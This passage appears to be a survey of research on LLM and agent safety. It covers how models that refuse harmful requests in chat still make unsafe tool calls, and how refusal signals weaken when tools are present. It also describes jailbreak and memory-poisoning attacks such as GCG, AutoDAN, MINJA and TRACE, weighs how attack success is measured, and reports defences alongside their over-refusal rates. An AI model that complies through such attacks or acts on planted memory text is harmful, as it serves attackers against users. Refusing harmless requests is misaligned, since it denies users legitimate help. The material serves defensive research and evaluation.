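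Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and an ordinary prompt, it made an unsafe tool call for 150 of those 289, a divergence of 51.9%. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls among refused requests, ordinary prompt | Unsafe calls among refused requests, pressured prompt | Unsafe calls among the other requests, ordinary prompt |
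|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 14% |

The study's highest figure, 66%, is for Qwen3-14B under pressure. But pressure made little difference in most models, and most of the gap appeared with ordinary prompts. Every model made fewer unsafe calls for requests it had refused in chat, so a chat refusal is some evidence of how a model will act as an agent. Llama-3.1-70B made about half as many unsafe calls for those requests, but Qwen3-14B's refusals in chat were of little use in predicting its calls.

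Command R7B looks safest mainly because it seldom used its tools. It called a tool for 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool for 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. Across the five models, 73% to 100% of the calls made for harmful requests were unsafe.

Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced divergence in all five models, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. A system prompt that encouraged tool use raised divergence from 25% to 49% in Mistral.

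The agents in this study were very simple, with no planning or memory. The researchers examined the calls without running them, so a 66% divergence means the model wrote an unsafe call, not that it completed a harmful task. The prompts for the tool runs also named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the tools. Some divergence would probably appear between any two wordings of a request, because a model that refuses one may answer the other.

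### Seeing the tools is often enough

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept the request the same and changed only the instructions and tools around it. They took their requests from AgentHarm, Andriushchenko and colleagues' benchmark of multi-step tasks, which Hadeliya and colleagues had also used.

AgentHarm's evaluation set has 176 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as fraud and cybercrime, and 176 harmless requests that involve similar tasks and tools. The harmless requests show whether an agent refuses indiscriminately. But accuracy over the whole set can mislead, because an agent that complies with every request scores 50%. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 52.2% while refusing only 5.0% of the harmful requests.

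Rodríguez and colleagues tested eight open models under several conditions. In the first, the model had no tools and had to answer in prose. In the second, a system prompt told it to act as an agent, but it still had no tools. In the third, it could see the tools but had to answer in prose. In the last, it could see the tools and had to use them. These are the shares of harmful requests that each model refused:

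| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, answer in prose | Tools visible, told to use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
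| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Telling the models that they were agents had no consistent effect on refusals. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the instructions still asked for prose, and accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop. That share rose to between 35% and 88% in another version of the third condition, where the system prompt also contained a conflicting instruction to write tool calls.

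A model's refusal rate in chat is a poor predictor of its refusal rate with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but with tools one refused 9.6% of the requests and the other 78.0%.

Rodríguez and colleagues scored the conditions differently. In chat, a judge model decided whether the reply complied. When tools were available, the researchers checked whether the model had called one of the functions the harmful task required. That check wouldn't count a harmful answer in prose or a failed attempt at a call as compliance, so the drop may be larger than the table shows. The researchers acknowledge that the differences in wording and scoring could explain part of the gap.

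### What the tool descriptions do to the refusal signal

Pan and colleagues used the refusal score, the position of an activation along the refusal direction, to find out which part of an agent's input was responsible. They took 400 harmful requests for agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each one into a harmless request with the same scenario and tools. They computed the refusal direction from chat prompts and tested how well the score separated harmful from harmless requests as they added each part of the agent's input.

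They report the separation as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent role and instructions, no tool descriptions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
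| Full agent input | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Full input, tool descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full input, tool descriptions in nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool descriptions caused the largest drop in every model, and the padded chat prompts rule out length as the main reason. The last two rows test whether the drop comes from the descriptions' meaning or their format. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text, without the schema's brackets, nesting and type labels, restored much of the separation. Keeping the schema but replacing the words with pronounceable nonsense made little difference. Pan and colleagues conclude that the format causes most of the drop, and suggest that training on tool use has taught models to treat a schema as a cue to act.

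They also tested this by changing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the average shift that the schema format causes on harmful requests and subtracted it while the model wrote its reply. Refusals rose from 5.0% to 47.5%, and harmful calls fell from 95.0% to 45.0%, so the format has some causal effect on refusals, at least in this model. Subtracting twice as much made 77.5% of the outputs unusable.

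The effect may be weaker in other models. In a further test on AgentHarm, Pan and colleagues had four models judge whether each request was safe before acting on it. The models refused an average of 70.6% of the harmful requests when they read the tool descriptions as plain text for this step, and 45.0% when they read them as a schema. The whole improvement came from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, because plain text raised Gemini 3.1 Flash's refusal rate by nine points and lowered GPT-5.4-mini's by the same amount.

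### A weaker signal or a higher threshold?

Pan and colleagues describe schemas as weakening a refusal signal. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that models with tools still detect harm, but refuse only at a higher level of harm. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because all the teams compute their directions in much the same way as Arditi and colleagues did, though Rodríguez and colleagues call the result a harm direction.

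The two groups' measurements for Llama-3.1-8B are also similar. In Rodríguez and colleagues' data, the direction computed from chat requests separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.947 in chat and 0.809 with tools. A direction computed from the tool requests raised the second figure to 0.892. Pan and colleagues' equivalent figures are 0.927, 0.740 and 0.834. So the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones when it has tools, but the chat direction captures this less well. The cosine similarity between Rodríguez and colleagues' two directions was only 0.22.

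To support the idea of a higher threshold, Rodríguez and colleagues compared requests with the same harm score in the two settings. In chat, models refused at almost any score, but with tools they mostly complied until the score was high. Refusal rates differed most, by 43 to 98 percentage points, among the requests that the model represented as least harmful.

A higher threshold would help explain a puzzling result from Gupta and colleagues. The refusal score fell in four of their five models when tools were present, and a lower score predicted an unsafe call in all five, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86. But restoring the score in each tool run to its value in the matching chat run reversed only 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama-3.1-70B, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R7B.

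Suppose a request scores 4 in chat, where the model refuses anything above 2. When the model has tools, the score falls to 3 and the refusal threshold rises to 5, so the model complies. Restoring the score to 4 would not make the model refuse, because 4 is still below 5.

Gemma was the exception, with 90% of its unsafe calls reversed, though it had made only about 40 in the 300 runs. In all five models, most reversals happened because the model made no call. When a model still made a call, it was unsafe 80% to 96% of the time. The refusal direction seems to influence whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Adding more of it reduced tool use on harmless requests as well as unsafe calls. In Qwen, the strongest setting that still gave coherent output reduced unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, and tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%.

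Gupta and colleagues' refusal directions weren't very good, however. Only the one for Command R7B passed Arditi and colleagues' check that erasing a direction barely changes a model's output on harmless prompts. Erasing Qwen's direction should have made it refuse fewer harmful requests in chat, but its refusal rate rose from 78% to 94%. Better directions might have reversed more of the unsafe calls. The 34% for Command R7B, still a minority, is probably the most trustworthy of the five figures.

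Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gap comes from pretraining, safety training, training on tool use or some combination. They also switched off reasoning where they could, so models that reason before acting may behave differently.

### Tool refusals are easier to break

These comparisons mostly used plain requests. Rodríguez and colleagues also ran the gradient-based attack GCG against seven of their models, using prompts that each model refused both in chat and with tools. They allowed 40 optimisation steps, whereas Zou and colleagues had used 500.

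GCG broke every tool refusal it attacked in Llama-3.1-70B, typically within two steps, and none of the chat refusals. It broke 92% of tool refusals and 25% of chat refusals in Qwen3-8B, and 100% and 92% in Ministral-3-8B. The two Gemma models were the most resistant. GCG broke none of their chat refusals but still broke 20% to 25% of their tool refusals.

Most of these percentages are consistent with a sample of 12 prompts per model, so the exact rates are uncertain. The attack also aimed for different strings of tokens in the two settings, a tool call from the agent and an agreeing sentence in chat, and one may be easier to produce. Still, the difference went in the same direction in all seven models. An automated attack measured only on chat could therefore look weaker than it would be against an agent.

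### Answering harmful questions after using tools

A tool can weaken a model's refusals even when the tool has no harmful use itself. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that can process images, including several large commercial ones. The harmful requests paired a picture with a question, such as a photo of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. The tools only helped the model examine the picture, for example by zooming in or reading text. The researchers checked whether the model refused in its final answer.

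With tools, all 11 models had a higher rate of failing to refuse on each of three benchmarks, with an average increase of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest failure rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%. GPT-5.4 went from 14.6% to 16.8%, and GLM-5V-Turbo from 38.7% to 51.3%. In a separate test with Google's own image tools, Gemini 3 Flash's failure rate rose from 33.1% to 48.2%.

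These increases are much smaller than most of the drops on AgentHarm, but the studies measured different things. Takehi and colleagues' models had no tool that could carry out the harmful act, so they could do harm only through their written answers.

Takehi and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is "context dilution", in which tool results pile up and the harmful request becomes less prominent. In cases that a model had refused without tools, it failed more often when it made more tool calls. That is weak evidence, because a model that recognises the harm at once has no reason to call a tool, so early refusals would produce the same pattern even without dilution. A second experiment is more convincing, in which repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer reduced failures by an average of 7.6%.

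The researchers' second explanation, "safety focus displacement", is that the model becomes occupied with describing what the tools found. When the model had used tools, 52.3% of its refusals began with a description of the picture, whereas most refusals without tools began by declining directly. If alignment is shallow, such openings would be risky because the reply no longer starts with a refusal. But the researchers counted only replies that ended in a refusal, so the figures can't show that these openings cause failures.

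The content of the tools' output doesn't seem to matter much. When the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the failure rate stayed at about 34%.

Context dilution can't explain the results of Gupta or Rodríguez and their colleagues, whose models made their first call before any tool had returned anything. It could add to the problem in longer tasks, although Hadeliya and colleagues' mixed results with padded contexts suggest the effect would vary by model. Pan and colleagues' account can explain why a model makes a harmful first call, but not why repeating the request later should help.

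### Unsafe plans behind safe answers

An agent can go wrong in places other than its final answer. Mia and colleagues built a test agent with tools, a search function, a memory and a replaceable defence module, and had GPT-5-mini judge several parts of its work separately. By default, Qwen3.5-4B chose the tools and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the final answer.

Researchers gave an agent harmful tasks from a version of AgentHarm, then repeated the tasks under three automated attacks. AgenticRed evolves jailbreak prompts, MINJA plants text in the agent's memory, and TRACE targets the agent's planning.

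| Condition | ASR in the final answer | Unsafe plans | Unsafe tool interactions | Unsafe memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | 26.0% | 75.0% | not applicable |
| AgenticRed | 25.0% | 35.1% | 60.6% | not reported |
| MINJA | 17.3% | not reported | not reported | 93.2% |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 91.5% | 68.4% | not reported |

TRACE raised the share of unsafe plans from 26.0% to 91.5%, but the attack success rate in the final answer was slightly lower than with no attack. Someone who read only the final answers would have concluded that TRACE had failed. With a defence called Self-Eval, none of the three attacks produced a harmful final answer, yet 93.6% of the plans under TRACE were unsafe.

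Agents act before they report, so a filter on the final answer comes too late to stop a tool call. For example, an agent booking a trip to Lisbon might plan to send the traveller's passport scan to a stranger. If it drops that step, the plan does no harm and is only a warning sign. But if it sends the scan and then writes that it can't help with the request, the final answer is safe even though the stranger already has the scan.

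Memory raises a different problem because it outlasts the task. A false note about where to send documents might not affect today's booking but might redirect the documents for the next one. Under MINJA, the agent retrieved the planted text in every case, but the final ASR rose only from 13.5% to 17.3%. The test measured answers to the current tasks, so it can't show how the stored text might affect later sessions.

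Mia and colleagues conclude that low ASR in the final answer can hide severe compromise. Their figures clearly show that the final answer is a poor guide to whether the plan was safe. They are weaker evidence that unsafe plans led to unsafe actions, because unsafe tool interactions fell from 75.0% to 68.4% under TRACE. Some of the measures may also reflect the subject of the tasks. Even without an attack, 94.1% of the agent's search inputs counted as unsafe, perhaps because any search related to a harmful task includes harmful terms.

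The counts are also small. The final ASRs are consistent with a total of 52 tasks, which would mean that TRACE succeeded on six and the run without an attack on seven. The 91.5% is consistent with 43 unsafe plans out of 47.

The choice of models also limits the results. A model with 8 billion parameters may give a harmless final answer because it can't do the task well, and the judge counted only answers that gave meaningful help. If Qwen3.5-4B chose the tools in these runs too, an unsafe tool interaction followed by a safe answer may reflect a difference between two models rather than a change in one model's behavior. The same tests on a single, more capable model could give quite different results.

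Widely used products also have weaknesses. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used automated red-teaming on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running with other companies' models, and found a core set of weaknesses in both.

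## How success is measured and how well these attacks still work

Researchers have only a chatbot's answers to judge, but different ways of scoring the same answers can produce very different attack success rates (ASRs). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on Llama-2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. The average ASR was 68.3% when they checked for refusal phrases, 20.0% with a trained classifier, and 26.8% with a Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT benchmark's scoring instructions.

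### Refusal phrases

The judge that takes the least computation is a list of refusal phrases like AutoDAN's, which can count nonsense as a success and a full answer with a legal warning as a failure. One of the eight attacks translates the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by the phrase list, the highest of any attack, and 2.7% when judged by the StrongREJECT instructions, the lowest. The researchers read Vicuna's replies and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

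AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna fell from 97.7% with the phrase list to 91.7% with GPT-4's recheck, a difference of 31 requests out of 520. The recheck also changed which method looked best. On Vicuna, the simpler version of AutoDAN, which uses only sentence rounds, scored higher than the full version, at 95.0%. On Guanaco, GCG scored 97.5% and the full version 93.7%.

Liu and colleagues also compared several judges with people. Five participants voted on whether each of 50 Llama-2 replies to GCG prompts answered the request. The third column below is calculated from the published success and agreement rates.

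| Judge | Replies marked as successes | Of these, also successes by majority vote | Agreement with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, majority vote | 7 | 7 | – |
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 1 | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 7 | 90% |
| Vicuna-33B | 11 | 3 | 76% |
| Llama-2-13B | 17 | 1 | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 3 | 24% |

The phrase list and the participants both give an ASR of 14%, but they agree on only one of the seven successes, so a judge can produce the right rate while misjudging which attacks succeeded. GPT-4's rate of 24% is further from the participants' rate, but it found every success they found and added five more. GPT-3.5's 37 may partly be an artefact, because the researchers counted a success whenever OpenAI's content filter blocked the judge's own request.

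### Model judges

A judge's precision is the share of the replies it marks as successes that people also consider successes. Its recall is the share of people's successes that it also marks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured both on 596 replies that people had labelled. HarmBench's trained classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94 but recalls of only 0.06 to 0.65. For every 100 replies that people considered successful, the classifier would report about 117 successes and the strictest chat model would report six or seven.

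The chat models were also easy to mislead. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful reply reversed their verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A single refusal sentence at the start of the reply was often enough. Models sometimes apologise and then answer anyway, so a judge with this weakness could miss real jailbreaks.

The same scoring instructions can give conflicting results. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a recall of 25.7% for StrongREJECT's method on a set of 330 replies and attributes this to the method's abstract criteria. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used the same set and got an F1 score of 85.0%, which requires a recall of at least 74%. Mu ran the instructions on a model without safety training so that the judge wouldn't refuse to read harmful text. The choice of model or passing score probably explains the gap.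 If so, "judged with StrongREJECT" doesn't fully describe how a test was scored.

### Human review

Researchers usually check automated judges against human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, spent their whole $2,500 labelling budget on 1,361 replies. Their automated judge could score nearly three times as many replies, from a dozen jailbreaks on 313 requests each, for under a dollar.

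Human judgments also depend on the instructions. Deng and colleagues checked MASTERKEY's early results by hand and counted any attempt to answer as a success. Souly and colleagues point out that one MASTERKEY question asks for classified information about nuclear weapons, which no model should have seen, so an invented answer would have passed.

### Is the answer any use?

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure how much a reply would help someone with a harmful aim. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is

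$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 2 for specificity and 3 for how convincing it is becomes 0.25 and 0.5, which gives a score of 0.375. Nguyen and colleagues required more than 0.5 for a success, so this reply would fail. It would pass easily under the lenient rule in Reddy and colleagues' AutoAdv study.

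Compared with the ratings of five paid labellers, phrase lists overestimated the harmfulness of replies by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier were each off by about 0.01, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, used as a judge, underestimated harmfulness by 0.16. None of these methods looks up the facts, and a convincing reply can be wrong.

Phrase lists overestimate success partly because jailbreaks can make models less capable. Souly and colleagues tested this with Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so a jailbreak could only affect the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that best stopped other models from refusing tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. An attacker who needs working code may therefore gain little from a jailbreak that scores well on a test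 for refusals.

### Repeated tries

Most published success rates count a request as a success if any of several tries works. If each try has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If an attack has a 5% chance of success per try, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Two papers could therefore correctly report 5% and 40% for the same attack on the same model.

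Readers can't convert one rate into the other, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose five requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 95 never do. The rate is again 5% for one try, but it is still 5% after ten. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw this effect in Llama 2 when they raised the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate over 49 tries rose. This happened because more requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over many tries.

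An earlier paper by Huang and colleagues reported that changing the sampling settings of Llama 2 13B jailbroke it on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first figure came from the best of 392 replies per request and the second from a single reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

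Repeating a request unchanged can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, with a slightly different judge.

Nguyen and colleagues found something similar at an ordinary temperature. Llama-2 7B refused all 50 of their plain requests when asked once, but when they asked 100 times, every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase. The success rate was 50% when judged with the StrongREJECT instructions and about 42% when one of the researchers read the replies informally. Part of the increase may come from judging errors, because more replies mean more chances for a mistake. If a judge wrongly passed 1% of bad replies and its errors were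 independent, it would pass at least one of 100 bad replies for 63% of requests.

The number of replies each attack is allowed can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, a rewriting attack allowed up to 25 replies per request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception, which uses nested fictional scenes and was allowed one reply. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks up to five replies, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

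The success rates for AutoDAN and MASTERKEY can't be used to rank the programs because they are measured differently. AutoDAN's 60.8% on Llama-2 is the share of requests that succeeded after a search of up to 100 iterations, while MASTERKEY's average of 21.6% is the share of individual queries that succeeded.

### What else has to match

The requests have to be comparable and harmful. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused include one for tips on adult dating apps. They considered one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. Without a jailbreak, requests from this set succeeded 31% of the time with Llama 2 and 52% with Vicuna, so a jailbreak can score high even if it adds nothing. Souly and colleagues also found repetition in AdvBench, where 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions,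 so a method that happens to work on that subject gets credit 24 times.

Success rates are comparable only if the system prompt, the attacker's access and the exact model version also match. A robust system prompt alone weakened AutoDAN on Llama-2, and one new version of GPT-3.5 stopped most of Shen and colleagues' handwritten prompts.

Using the same judge in both tests doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $h$ the share of real successes that the judge finds, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly passes, the expected measurement is

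$$\text{measured ASR}=h\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed 50% of the time against each of two models, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model's replies, the judge finds 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second model's replies, it finds 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures, which gives a measured rate of 60%. The second model looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed a similar problem in practice. Both of their judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

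### What the standard benchmarks corrected

Researchers built three benchmarks in 2024 to make results more comparable. *HarmBench* compared 18 attacks on 33 models under the same conditions, whereas earlier work had relied on an assortment of small tests. It includes plain requests, contextual requests that come with background material, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. It also supplies a trained classifier, which many later papers use to judge whether an attack succeeded.

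Researchers had no agreed procedure for evaluating jailbreaks, so Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) created *JailbreakBench*. The benchmark has 100 harmful behaviours and fixes the system prompts, chat formatting and scoring method. It also includes a leaderboard of attacks and defences and a public collection of the prompts that attacks produced, so that other researchers can test the same ones.

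StrongREJECT corrected problems with the requests as well as the scoring. Its 313 requests are specific and answerable, and the major models of the time refused all of them when asked plainly. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, which makes the replies easier to check and safer to publish. The set is therefore a weak test of whether a jailbreak can extract hard-to-find information.

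Mu tested the three benchmarks' judges against human labels on 400 replies. The StrongREJECT judge matched the labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench judge 88.3%. JADES, a newer judge that splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately, reached 92.3%. The JailbreakBench judge was the weakest of the six Mu tried. On the 330 replies that *JailMeter* also used, it matched the human labels 85.5% of the time, but a judge that called every reply a failure would have scored 78%. The published rates imply that it counted 30 failures as successes and missed 18 real successes. Most of these errors cancelled out, so its overall ASR was only about four points too high.

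### Scoring a whole conversation

A single success rate also doesn't show how a model behaves under continued pressure. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) scored every reply in a conversation from 1, a firm refusal, to 5, a complete and usable answer. The sequence of scores is the model's compliance trajectory. The attacker was a Llama-3.1 70B model fine-tuned to write attacks, because GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 served as both targets and judges. A conversation counted as a jailbreak once at least two judges scored a reply 4 or higher.

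Each target faced five harmful goals, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, two with Claude and one with each of the others. Three of the four jailbreaks happened in the first round and received a 5 from every judge. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 firmly refused, then complied when the attacker gave the request a professional pretext. In the other 11 conversations, scores varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2. Persistence evidently didn't make these models more likely to comply, though the attacker had been trained only on single prompts and may have been poor at applying pressure. In longer trial runs, it had gradually dropped its goal and started thanking the target for its insights.

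All three judges agreed on the jailbreaks that got straight 5s. They disagreed mostly over whether a reply was a firm refusal or a softer one that acknowledged the topic. For example, GPT-5.2's first refusal got a 1 from two judges and a 2 from Gemini. These differences don't affect the number of jailbreaks, but they affect the trajectory, which the method is meant to measure. Each model also judged its own replies, and there were too few conversations to tell whether this biased the scores.

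The overall rate of 26.7% is very uncertain. Even if the 15 conversations were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 52%. The ranking of the three companies' models depends on a difference of one conversation.

### Where the 2023 attacks stand

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) write in *MetaCipher*, an AAAI conference paper, that GCG, TAP and AutoDAN have become less effective against models with updated safety measures. They cite two earlier papers for this in an introduction that also presents their own new attack, so the claim is weak evidence by itself.

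Souly and colleagues' results support the claim for GCG. Its suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B, and the researchers suspect that developers had trained the newer models against them. Attacks in which one language model writes prompts for another did much better. Two of these, PAIR and the persuasion attack PAP, were the most effective of the 37 jailbreaks tested. Taking the best jailbreak for each request gave an average score of 0.95 on GPT-4o, although choosing the best of 37 raises the score in the same way as repeated tries.

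Nguyen and colleagues provide recent figures for AutoDAN on small open models:

| Target | Plain request, StrongREJECT instructions | AutoDAN, refusal phrases | AutoDAN, trained classifier | AutoDAN, StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 24% | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% | 16% | 46% |

AutoDAN still works on Qwen3-8B, by far the newest of the three models, which gave no useful answers to the plain requests. AutoDAN ranked third of the eight attacks on average when scored with the StrongREJECT instructions, ahead of GCG and PAIR. Its 4% on Llama-2 is far below the 60.8% that Liu and colleagues reported. Llama-2's weights haven't changed since 2023, so better safety training can't be the reason. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the attacks to their own software and weren't trying to reproduce the original scores, so the gap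 more likely comes from the setup. A low score in a new paper therefore doesn't prove that an attack has stopped working.

Even when AutoDAN was new, fewer than 1% of its transferred prompts worked on GPT-4, then the leading commercial model. Nobody can repeat MASTERKEY's original test because the companies have replaced all the chatbots it attacked.

None of the studies above measured AutoDAN or MASTERKEY against a current frontier model. Nguyen and colleagues' largest target had 8 billion parameters, and *ADVERSA* used a different attacker on models that already have successors. The closest evidence is from Ma and colleagues' *RedDarwin*, in which revised versions of published attacks succeeded on at least 80% of requests with three recent commercial models. The attacks had ten tries at each request, so the success rate for one try is probably lower. The result still suggests that revising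 old methods can make them work again after their original prompts have stopped working.

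## Defences and what they cost

Developers can defend a model by changing its training, screening and rewriting prompts, intervening while the model writes, checking its replies, or restricting an agent's tools. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so a low ASR means little without a measure of the harm to legitimate users. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gandalf the Red* that evaluations often overlook both this harm and attackers who adapt.

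### Safety training

Safety training adds no delay once it is finished, and it works well against plainly worded harmful requests. Mia and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no other defence, and it gave harmful help with only 2.5% of the 200 harmful requests in the XSTest benchmark. But when they ran nine published jailbreak attacks on it with 50 AdvBench requests, the attacks succeeded 34.0% of the time on average.

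Developers can also train a model against particular attacks, as Qi and colleagues did with prefilling. ReFAT trains a model to refuse even when something disturbs its internal refusal signal, and Safe Unlearning tries to suppress the harmful knowledge. Mia and colleagues note that such protection may weaken in other languages or against new attacks, and that it can make a model less useful. Training also doesn't enforce rules on an agent's tools or memory.

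### Screening and rewriting the prompt

A perplexity filter checks only how improbable a prompt's wording is, so it can catch GCG's gibberish but not AutoDAN's readable prompts. A fluent request for a phishing email, with no jailbreak, would pass too.

In a paraphrasing defence, another language model rewords the prompt before the target reads it. AutoDAN keeps a prompt because its particular words made the target likely to begin its reply by agreeing, but the paraphrase uses new words that the search never tested. Suppose one rewording in 50 works on a target. A search through several hundred will probably find a few that work, but a paraphrase of one of them may have little more than a one-in-50 chance of working. Paraphrasing should help less on a weakly trained model, where many rewordings work. This fits Liu and colleagues' test on Vicuna, in which most of AutoDAN's prompts still worked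 after paraphrasing.

Other defences change or check the prompt. Self-Reminder adds an instruction to answer safely, and In-Context Defense (ICD) adds examples of safe behaviour. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results, which should disrupt a suffix that depends on exact characters. Erase-and-Check repeatedly removes tokens and checks whether what remains is harmful. Prompt Guard is a classifier that screens prompts for attacks. If a defence checks only the user's first message, an agent can still read malicious text later in a web page or a tool's output.

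### Intervening during and after the reply

Some defences act on the model while it generates text. SafeDecoding uses a second, safety-trained model to adjust the probability of each token. SafeProbing tests whether the model detects harm in the answer it is generating. JBShield checks the model's activations for signs of a jailbreak and adjusts those activations. These methods can catch a prompt that looks harmless, but most need access to the model's internals, so someone who rents a closed model usually can't add them.

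Output checks can catch harmful material in a reply even when the prompt disguised the request. Llama Guard classifies replies as safe or unsafe. PARDEN prompts the model to repeat its own reply and treats a refusal as a warning sign. Aligner uses another model to rewrite the reply. Output checks can miss disguised answers, and they cannot stop a tool call that the agent has already made.

### Sixteen defences on one agent

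Mia and colleagues tested each of 16 defences on their test agent against the same nine attacks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the final answers, which GPT-5-mini judged and the researchers verified by hand. The table shows 12 of the defences. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that the agent fully or partly refused. The times are averages per XSTest request.

| Defence | ASR, AutoDAN | Average ASR, nine attacks | Over-refusal | Response time |
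|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 s |
| Self-Reminder | 20% | 6.4% | 22.0% | 14.7 s |
| In-Context Defense | 66% | 20.2% | 7.2% | 13.3 s |
| Paraphrasing | 0% | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41.5 s |
| SmoothLLM | 48% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 59.3 s |
| Erase-and-Check | 46% | 21.1% | 46.8% | 19.2 s |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 14.2 s |
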